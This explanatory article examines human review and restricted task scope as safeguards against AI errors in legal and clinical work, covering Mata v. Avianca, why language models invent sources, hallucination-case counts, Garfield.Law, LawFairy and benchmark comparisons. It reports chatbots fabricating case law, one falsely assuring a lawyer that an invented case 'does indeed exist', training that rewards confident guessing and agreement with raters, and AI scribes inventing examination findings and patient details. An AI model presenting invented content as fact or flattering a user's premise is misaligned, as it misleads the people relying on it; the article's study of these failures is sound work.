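# Human review and restricted task scope as safeguards against AI error in legal and professional work

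## The two safeguards and the errors they are meant to stop

Lawyers, courts and other professionals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find sources, summarise documents and draft text. They rely mainly on two safeguards against its mistakes. Scope restriction limits an AI system to a defined task on which it has been tested, with set inputs, sources and outputs. In human review, a person checks an output before it is used and can change or reject it. Much of the evidence on both safeguards comes from law, where anyone with access to the published record can check a citation against it.

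*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which he assumed was a search engine. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue his point and then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT supplied decisions with courts, dates and quotations, but at least six of them did not exist.

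A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, did review the document, which he signed because Schwartz could not practise in that court. He read it for flow and grammar, opened none of the cited cases, and trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty-five years. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points Mata's side cited them for. The court also searched for the cases and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and made clear that he would have viewed the matter quite differently if they had admitted the problem early. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyer remains responsible for making sure a filing is accurate.

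### Why a language model invents sources

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow others, and that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It doesn't look anything up unless it is connected to a database. It produces true and false citations by the same process, and both follow the form of real citations in the training text: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content that a model invents and presents as fact.

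Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the error by way of a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model fresh from its initial training must produce errors at a rate of at least

2 × (misclassification rate on the yes-or-no task) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. The two subtracted terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it well. Birthdays do not: each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the name points to the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of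 them wrong. A legal citation is partly like spelling and partly like a birthday. The format is regular, but no pattern tells a model which case begins on a given page of a given volume.

A model could avoid such errors by answering that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident, fluent text to hedged text.

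Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems fetch documents first and write their answers from them, which makes the sources more likely to be real. But the language model can still misstate what it fetched. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a test in which commercial legal tools built this way hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

### The errors, from easiest to hardest to see

An invented source is the easiest error to find, because the checker only has to look it up in an index. Searching for the citation in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main paid legal databases, or in the free CourtListener will usually show whether it leads to a case. The checker must also compare the names. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a lawyer in Pennsylvania who cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A failed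 search should also be treated as a warning. Schwartz looked for one of his cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but testified that he had supposed such cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

If a citation contains a false quotation or a wrong page number, looking up the case won't reveal the error, because the case is real. The checker has to open the opinion and search for the words. That can be impossible without a paid subscription because free databases often leave out the official page numbers, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (reported in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

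An unsupported citation is a real source cited for a claim it does not support. In one filing that Liu and colleagues collected, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement. The opinion does not address that question. Such a citation passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking the status of a case, and may well pass a quick skim because the case concerns a related area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns. To catch it, someone must compare the relevant part of the opinion with the lawyer's exact claim.

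Careful reading cannot catch outdated law, because the text of a decision doesn't change when a higher court overturns it. The checker needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions; the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is still building a free one.

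A reviewer can't find an omission by looking up what is on the page. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief can still be correct. To find the gap, a lawyer must know the client and the case and be willing to redo part of the research.

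The hardest error to see in the finished text is a mistaken premise that the system took from its user. Schwartz's prompts assumed the answer he wanted. According to Inner City Press's live notes of the sanctions hearing, Castel asked him whether he had asked ChatGPT what the law was, or only for a case to support him. Training may make this worse, since human raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). A reviewer who receives only the brief never sees the prompt. The remedy is to ask the legal question again in neutral terms and to search for authority on the other side. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca had asked Schwartz whether contrary precedent existed.

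### How many cases have come to light

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of these incidents, in 2025. It classifies the errors in each incident, and many filings contain several kinds. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

The database held 116 cases in May 2025, when the software developer Willison (2025) wrote about it. By 29 December it held about 712, roughly 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By the end of May 2026, Charlotin had recorded 1,522. Demir, writing in October 2026, took 2,203 matters from it, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of these, or about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. *Meet the researcher tracking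 hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), dated 23 November, gives the latest count, 2,334.

The total is still rising, but new cases are being added more slowly. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight free ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025, so the improvement would have to be recent or come from other products. Some of the drop could also be due to delays in adding recent decisions to the database.

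Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out bare allegations, except for a few he calls judgment calls. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States. Most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Editors at the paid databases Lexis and Westlaw also attach warnings to such decisions, but they had flagged fewer. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw 797, compared with Charlotin's 1,058 for the United States, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

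All these figures are lower bounds. An error enters the database only if it remains in a filing, someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Errors in contracts and letters of advice normally never get that far, nor do errors in briefs that nobody checked. The selection also favours errors that are easy to see. Anyone who looks up an invented case can discover that it doesn't exist, while a dropped argument looks like an ordinary choice by the lawyer. But a few entries may be human mistakes wrongly attributed to AI, because courts often infer its use without proof.

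No one can turn the count into an error rate either, meaning the share of AI outputs that are wrong before a person checks them. That would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, including those without errors. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the cases courts have caught, but the count does not show how many they missed.

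*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, rather than starting from complaints. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, of which moderators and journals had caught only a fraction.

### How the safeguards work, and when they combine

Scope restriction acts before the error occurs. A tool for Schwartz's problem might accept only questions about federal air-travel law, draw only on a database of published decisions, and return only passages from them with links. Its makers could then test it on a few hundred questions with known answers. RAG can supply the limit on sources, but a RAG system that accepts any question has no defined task. A general chatbot used as a legal search engine, as in *Mata*, has none of these limits.

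Human review acts after the system has produced output, and it takes two forms. Under approval, often called human-in-the-loop, no output is used until someone has passed it. Under monitoring, or human-on-the-loop, the system proceeds while someone watches and intervenes if needed. The difference matters most when the reviewer is busy or inattentive, because a monitored system carries on, errors included, while work that needs approval waits unless the approver signs without looking. Monitoring suits agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human input, because stopping for approval at every step would use up much of the time saved. *Mata* formally had approval, since LoDuca had to sign, but he checked the grammar and missed the legal errors.

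An error still present when the work is handed over or filed is an escaped error, even if an opponent finds it a fortnight later. Scope restriction lowers the error rate. Review raises the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. Together they give

escaped errors as a share of all outputs = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If 10% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, 2% escape. Halving the error rate should halve that to 1%, but only if the reviewer still catches 80% of the remaining errors, which is doubtful. Suppose a batch of AI drafts contains 80 citations to invented cases and 20 to real cases that do not support the claims made. The reviewer looks up every case but reads few of them, and so catches 76 of the invented citations and 8 of the unsupported ones, letting 16 errors escape. Restricting the tool to a database of real cases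 would eliminate the invented citations and cut the number of errors from 100 to 20, but 12 would still escape, because the reviewer was already catching most of the errors that the restriction removed.

The safeguards can also weaken each other through the reviewer's habits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against contrary evidence or one's own judgment, may well grow when the machine is usually right. A check that draws on the same source as the draft also tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. For example, when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

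## How a task boundary is drawn and enforced

To restrict an AI system's scope, its makers define the task, collect representative cases and test the system on them. They also decide which inputs and outputs to allow, enforce those limits in software, and monitor the system once people use it. Garfield.Law, an English law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, has publicly described much of this work. Its founders are Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, who trained in quantum physics.

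### Defining the task and finding test cases

A definition is precise enough if two people would usually agree on whether a given case falls inside it. "Legal research" is too vague to test. "Claims for unpaid invoices of up to £10,000 in the small claims court" is much more precise, though someone would still have to decide whether it covers a claim that combines an invoice with compensation for late delivery. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* (2025), Young explained that small debt cases involve many facts and a lot of procedure but little complicated law. He and Long call them "closed problem spaces". A debtor may pay, ignore the claim, admit it and ask for time, or defend it, perhaps with a counterclaim, but each path eventually ends.

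The test cases should resemble the work that will arrive, in roughly the same proportions, including bad scans, missing contracts and people who have no valid claim. A new service has no past users to draw on, so Garfield's engineers had a language model play people who were owed small sums, and some who weren't, to see whether the system classified them correctly. Long said the team spent perhaps 30% to 40% of its time building the product and most of its time testing it. Engineers can run many simulated users at once at low cost, but a language model may well describe a debt more clearly than a busy plumber would. Young had planned a quiet six-month launch to see how real claims fared at each stage of the court process, but the *Financial Times* found out about the firm.

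Garfield uses language models to extract dates, amounts and names from the invoices and contracts that users upload. A rule-based program controls what the language models can do next. Young likens this program to having his years of practice in charge. The system records each user's path through a claim, and the firm uses language models to look for points where something went wrong. Young and Long also report to their regulator every quarter.

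### What each limit removes and what it leaves

Fixed answer options prevent a system from inventing an answer, because it can return only what its makers have written. It can still choose the wrong option, and if none of the options is right, it has to. A list of visa types therefore needs an entry such as "none of these: ask a lawyer", and the makers need test cases for which that is the correct answer.

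A closed set of source documents prevents citations to invented sources if the software checks each citation against the set. The system can still misread a real document, as the commercial legal tools in Demir's account did. It may also write a fluent answer without the controlling case if that case is missing from the set, so someone has to keep the set complete and current.

A program can check quotations mechanically by comparing each quoted passage with the stored original and blocking any that differ. This is one of the cheapest checks available, and even large firms could use it. Owens (2026) reports in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that a London court reprimanded the law firm Pinsent Masons over AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation. Matching the letters against the statute would have caught both errors. The check would miss an accurate quotation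 that leaves out an exception in the next sentence. It also can't verify paraphrases, which have no exact original, or detect an outdated quotation if the database holds a version of the statute that Parliament has since amended.

Switching off a function removes a whole class of errors, but also the function's benefits. Garfield, for example, cannot propose case law. This is a small loss for its users, because most small debt disputes are about facts rather than law, but a claimant who needs a precedent must look elsewhere. The strength of such a limit depends on how it is built. A written instruction telling a language model not to cite cases is weak, because models do not always follow instructions. A document template with no place for a citation is stronger, especially if a second program searches the finished text for anything that looks like a citation.

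Refusing out-of-scope requests prevents errors on untested cases, but only if the system recognises those requests. Numerical limits are easy to enforce. Garfield uses ordinary program code, not a language model's judgment, to check that a claim is within the £10,000 limit and that the deadline for bringing it has not passed. But the code relies on the facts it is given, so if a language model reads £95,000 on an invoice as £9,500, the claim passes. Limits that depend on meaning are harder to enforce, because a case can look routine and still fall under an unusual exception. A strict filter will also turn away some cases that the system could have handled. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence is low, which is a separate mechanism and can apply to questions well inside the task.

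Requiring the user's approval before each step makes human review part of the task boundary. Garfield might show a user that it has treated a company number on an invoice as the user's own. The user can correct this before the number goes into a letter, and can correct a mistake in the letter before it carries over into the claim form. But users can only catch errors they know enough to recognize. A freelancer who would probably notice a wrong invoice date may not notice that a letter demands the wrong rate of interest.

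### How much a clean test proves

All these limits can hold while the answer is still wrong, so the makers also need to know how often that happens. Suppose a system gets a share p of its cases wrong. If the cases are independent, its chance of getting through k of them without an error is (1 − p)^k. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

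The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean cases, the testers can claim an error rate below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 slightly less than 5% of the time. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 clean cases.

A single error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need 473 cases with no more than one error to get back under 1%. Good systems often fail this test too. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the makers fix the faults and run the same 300 cases again, the second result proves little, because they have now adjusted the system to those cases. They need new cases for the retest, and again whenever they change the language model.

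The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. According to *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a profile of Garfield in 中国新闻周刊 (*China Newsweek*), debtors defend only about 1% of the firm's claims. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about three defended ones. Three clean cases rule out only error rates above 63%, so the testers could accurately report an overall error rate below 1% and still know almost nothing about the defended claims, which are the most likely to reach a judge. They would have to collect a separate, much larger set of defended claims.

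The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per document or per case. A defended claim may need nine documents: a letter before the claim, the claim, a response to the defence and counterclaim, a court questionnaire, four witness statements and a bundle of evidence. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the case is almost 9%.

A language model may also answer a question correctly once and fail it the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual instruction about the format of an answer. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From these runs they calculated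 how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if all sixteen tries were correct, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The gaps between models were also wider on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen had to be correct.

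If every try had an independent 3% risk of error, only about 61% of families would pass, rather than 86%. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions, which they failed repeatedly while answering close variants correctly. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failing question. Testers who try only one wording of each case will therefore miss many faults, even if they repeat it many times.

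These percentages do not estimate how often the models make mistakes in legal work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. That range is more relevant to legal drafting, which is mostly text, although a tool that reads photographed invoices also depends on vision.

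Testers of a legal tool should therefore write each test case in several wordings and run each wording several times. The extra runs do not increase k, because ten runs of 30 cases still count as 30 cases. If all the runs are clean, they support a claim that the error rate is under about 10%.

### Garfield.Law since its authorisation

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales, announced that it had authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield. Before authorising it, the regulator sought reassurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, keeping information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest. The regulator highlighted that the system cannot propose case law and takes a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors remain responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and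 the firm must carry insurance. The arrangements also included closer oversight of claims during the launch.

In the process described in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and looks up the debtor's solvency in the companies register. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, the user answers questions about the reasons given and the system drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor doesn't answer, and prepare the papers for trial.

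Young checked all the output himself at first, which the Law Gazette pointed out would not be viable if the system became widely used. He told Legal Futures that once he was confident in the results he would move to "risk-based sampling", which normally means checking a selection of documents weighted towards the riskier ones. He does not seem to have made that change yet. In April 2026 he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer still checked every document written by a language model before it went out. In August, 中国新闻周刊 reported that Young reviewed all the documents personally, some of them in a few seconds. The firm had handled about 700 claims by then, or fewer than two a day since its authorisation, so one person could still do all the checking.

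Young told Thomas that the lawyers rarely need to change anything, and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". A reviewer can make a correct document worse, but a low rate of changes can also mean that reviewers are missing errors. If a reviewer changes 1% of documents, perhaps only 1% were wrong, or perhaps 5% were wrong and the reviewer caught a fifth of them. Some of these reviews last only seconds, which makes it hard to rule out missed errors. A second lawyer could test for them by checking a random sample of the documents without seeing the first lawyer's decisions.

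The first trial involving Garfield took place in May 2026 at Wandsworth County Court in London. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which brought a counterclaim. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, she used Garfield for everything from the letter before claim to four witness statements and the trial bundle. A junior barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at the three-hour hearing. The judge later awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

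Owens wrote that Garfield had prepared all the documents without any human lawyer, and Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* gave a similar account of the work before trial. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Young's statements that a lawyer checks the documents. The lack of a lawyer would also be a poor reason to trust them, because Li found an error. He told 中国新闻周刊 that the papers were unexpectedly professional and the witness statements thorough, but that the system had miscalculated the interest on the debt. He emailed the firm to ask for a correction.

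We can learn more about the safeguards from that mistake than from the victory. Calculating interest is part of Garfield's task, and ordinary code can do it reliably if it has the right dates, amounts and rate. The ban on case law had no bearing on the mistake. If Young reviewed those papers, as he says he reviews all of them, he and the client both missed the wrong figure, and a third person, who had to present the claim in court, noticed it.

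The victory is weak evidence of accuracy. Taquidir had about 150 pages of evidence and the defendant had five, so she may have had the better case, and Li's advocacy may have helped. In Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Young took it as a compliment that the judge made no comment on Garfield's papers. But small claims judges have little reason to comment on a merely adequate document, and the Law Gazette reported that the court had not published the judgment. Even if the papers had been perfect, one clean case would rule out only error rates above 95%.

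The firm's other figures measure business results. It reported more than 600 claims and over £500,000 recovered or resolved by June 2026. Nearly all of those claims ended before a hearing, and a debtor who pays after receiving a letter has not necessarily checked the letter for errors. Young said at the launch that the firm could track the quality of its results mathematically. Neither he nor the SRA appears to have published an error rate, and there is no sign of an independent test.

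### LawFairy and coded rules

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. It assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or citizenship. Its founder, former corporate lawyer Raj Panasar, wrote the immigration rules into the software as a series of decisions. In Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026), he said that the same facts always produce the same result and that each outcome can be traced to a specific rule. Generative AI supports the interface but does not reach the legal conclusions.

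Garfield lets language models write documents but constrains the models with rules, while LawFairy keeps them out of the legal reasoning altogether. According to LawFairy's launch statement (LawFairy, 2026), the system delivers an outcome directly when a matter falls within defined rules and prepares a case file for a lawyer when the matter calls for interpretation or strategy. Sebastian Jenks, the firm's head of commercial, told Thomas that matters needing human input include protection claims and questions of whether an applicant is credible or whether a refusal would interfere disproportionately with family life.

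The coded approach eliminates the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured, because the software gives the same answer for the same facts until someone changes the code. But it applies a wrong rule just as consistently, so one coding mistake can affect every applicant with the same facts. The software also depends on what users enter. If an applicant misunderstands a question about time spent abroad and answers it incorrectly, the software will apply its rules to the wrong facts.

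Panasar says in Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* that he and others, including immigration lawyers, tested the system thousands of times, and that it needs no ongoing supervision. Thousands of tests can be enough if they target each rule separately, with cases just above and just below every threshold, but they cannot cover every combination of facts. Twenty yes-or-no questions produce more than a million combinations, and the service covers over 70 immigration and nationality routes. In Thomas's article, Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, identified the most likely gap. The system may fail to recognise that someone's facts bring in an exception or a discretionary element that the coded rules leave out. It would then not pass the matter to a lawyer, because nothing in the code would flag it as unusual.

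The claim that the system needs no supervision is also too strong, because this area of law changes so often. Panasar says he simply adjusts the code when legislation or a court ruling changes the rules, but someone still has to notice the change, interpret it and test the new version. A report produced in the meantime may be out of date.

*First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes LawFairy's first completed consumer case. A Swiss man learned that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right route and referred him the same day to a solicitor, Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, who found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application forward. The authorities approved it in September. It is unclear whether LawFairy should have found those further issues or leaves them to lawyers.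 The software corrected a human adviser's error, which is a reminder that the alternative to a restricted AI tool can also be wrong. But this is a single case that the company itself reported, and a solicitor worked on the application before it was approved.

No independent accuracy test of LawFairy seems to exist either. The SRA authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm, a spokesperson told Thomas, so its authorisation is not a substitute for such a test. According to Young, the SRA's view during Garfield's application was that matching a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. That is a sensible standard, but applying it would require error rates for both the system and human lawyers doing the same work. An outside body could measure both by taking several hundred closed cases, including a large share of defended claims or unusual visa histories, and asking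 lawyers to mark the errors without telling them who prepared each case.

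## Whether narrower tools make fewer errors, and how work leaves the tested task

No one has published error rates for Garfield or LawFairy, but researchers have compared other specialised tools with general chatbots. Vendors say the specialised tools are safer. Thomson Reuters, for example, says in *Beyond chatbots* that building its research tool on the Westlaw database reduces the risk of hallucination. Specialised tools did hallucinate less than general chatbots when researchers first tested them in 2024. In a later comparison they still cited better sources, but they were no more accurate about the law.

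### Specialised tools and general chatbots

Stanford University ran the first careful tests, which *AI on Trial* (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarises. In one study, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. In the next, researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended questions, registered them in advance, and put them to three RAG systems, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Some questions concerned legal doctrine, recent changes in the law or simple facts. Others contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, which she had joined.

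The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions. Westlaw's tool did so on more than 34%, which later papers report as 33%. A database of real cases does not help much when the search finds the wrong case. For example, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022.

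The gap between 58% and 17% overstates the benefit of specialising, because the two studies asked different questions. But the Stanford researchers also compared the legal tools with GPT-4, then a leading general model, and found that the legal tools made fewer errors. Their questions were deliberately hard, so a lawyer with routine queries might have seen fewer errors from all the systems. Vendors have changed their products since, but unchecked output from them still reaches court. Demir cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for points of law without checking them.

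By 2025 the gap had narrowed. The testing company Vals AI, in *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared ChatGPT with three specialised research tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 questions of the kind they meet in practice, with reference answers. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, the quality of the sources 40%, and presentation the rest. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the breakdown:

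| | Overall | Accuracy | Sources | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised legal tools | 76–78% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Lawyers without AI | 69% | 71% | 68% | 60% |

These scores are averages of partial marks, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. The specialised tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources and were level with it on accuracy. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest guidance, because it searches the open web. Makers of legal tools often restrict them to their own databases, which keeps out unreliable sources but also very recent ones. Lawyers did best on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thought they had an advantage where the work needed context or judgment.

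The results may make the specialised tools look better than they are, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The study therefore does not settle whether the tools most lawyers use are better than ChatGPT.

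*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer test, but it covers only general models. Thirteen models answered 413 questions written by practising attorneys, and they could search the web and the case law in CourtListener. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the attorneys had set, about nine on average, and every link led to the right authority. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions with search and 8.7% when it had to answer without searching.

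All thirteen models scored lower without the search tools, by an average of 22.5 points. This suggests that much of the advantage Stanford measured in 2024 came from access to documents, which general models can now also have. The companies that make those models are also entering the legal market. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant in October 2026, making it the fourth large AI company to build a legal product in five months.

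In medicine, two comparisons reached opposite conclusions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared answers without knowing which system wrote them, and a specialised tool came out ahead. The clinicians' questions in the first study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while those in the second came from users of OpenEvidence, a specialised tool. Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users, so the choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement.

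### A narrow subject is not a narrow task

A legal chatbot has a narrow subject, but its users can ask it for anything from a filing deadline to a strategy for an appeal. A narrow task also has a defined input and output. Most of the "specialised" tools in these comparisons are narrow only in subject, which may be why they did not do much better than general ones.

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender tried both kinds of narrowing. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how experienced defenders first sent 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's RAG tool, with access to a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers. Some answers invented citations, misdescribed the source material or missed legal nuance, and others were incomplete, long-winded or irrelevant. This figure isn't comparable with Stanford's because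 it counts long-winded answers as well as much more serious faults such as invented citations.

The office and the researchers then built a search tool with a narrower task. It searches 2,896 of the office's appellate briefs, internal documents and public directives, and returns the paragraphs that best match a query. A language model summarises the issue and facts of each case so that defenders can decide what to open, but it writes no new arguments or citations. The researchers decided not to include all case law, because the tool could then return decisions that later courts had overturned.

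Defenders tested the search tool with 194 queries and judged 66% of the paragraphs they rated to be relevant. The tool still made mistakes, but the narrower task made them less harmful and easier to spot. A defender loses a few seconds reading an irrelevant paragraph, while a false statement of law can end up in a brief.

Scores on short, defined legal exercises are also much higher than scores on open research. On 1 October 2026 the best model had 88.56% on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, about twice the best result in Drozdov and colleagues' test. Most of this gap probably comes from the marking, so it is weak evidence that narrow tasks are easier. In the research test, one missing element fails the whole answer. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored 85.4%. Strict marking makes sense for legal research, since a single missed exception can reverse the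 advice.

Some narrow tasks are hard for AI tools. In an earlier Vals AI study of seven defined legal tasks, the best tool scored about 95% at answering questions about a document, but lawyers beat every tool at redlining (marking changes to a contract).

Medical note-taking is a narrower task than almost anything in legal research. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and the clinician checks and signs it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, which produced 565 notes. Language models then searched the notes for errors, and two models tried to refute each important one against the transcript. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the research team reviewed a sample of 21 surviving errors and upheld 20.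 An independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

Many of the errors were serious. One note halved the maximum dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that no one had mentioned. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The scribes also invented patients' names and sexes when the recording did not give them. In a real clinic they might have had patient records to draw on, but 24.8% of the notes still had an error after Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates. A standard note has a place for each of these details, and the scribes seem to have filled the gaps instead of marking them as unknown. A fixed form needs an option for "not stated".

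The rate also depends heavily on how strictly one counts errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model confirmed 79.0% of a sample of possible errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Comparing error rates from different studies, including studies of human work, is therefore risky. The most useful comparisons apply one standard to both AI and human work. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that did this and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters.

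### Boundaries that users cannot see

The safety of even a well-tested tool depends on how well its users can tell where the tested task ends. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this in an experiment, first released in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some using GPT-4 and others working without AI. One group of tasks, built around launching a new shoe, suited the model well, and consultants with GPT-4 finished those about 25% faster and did better work.

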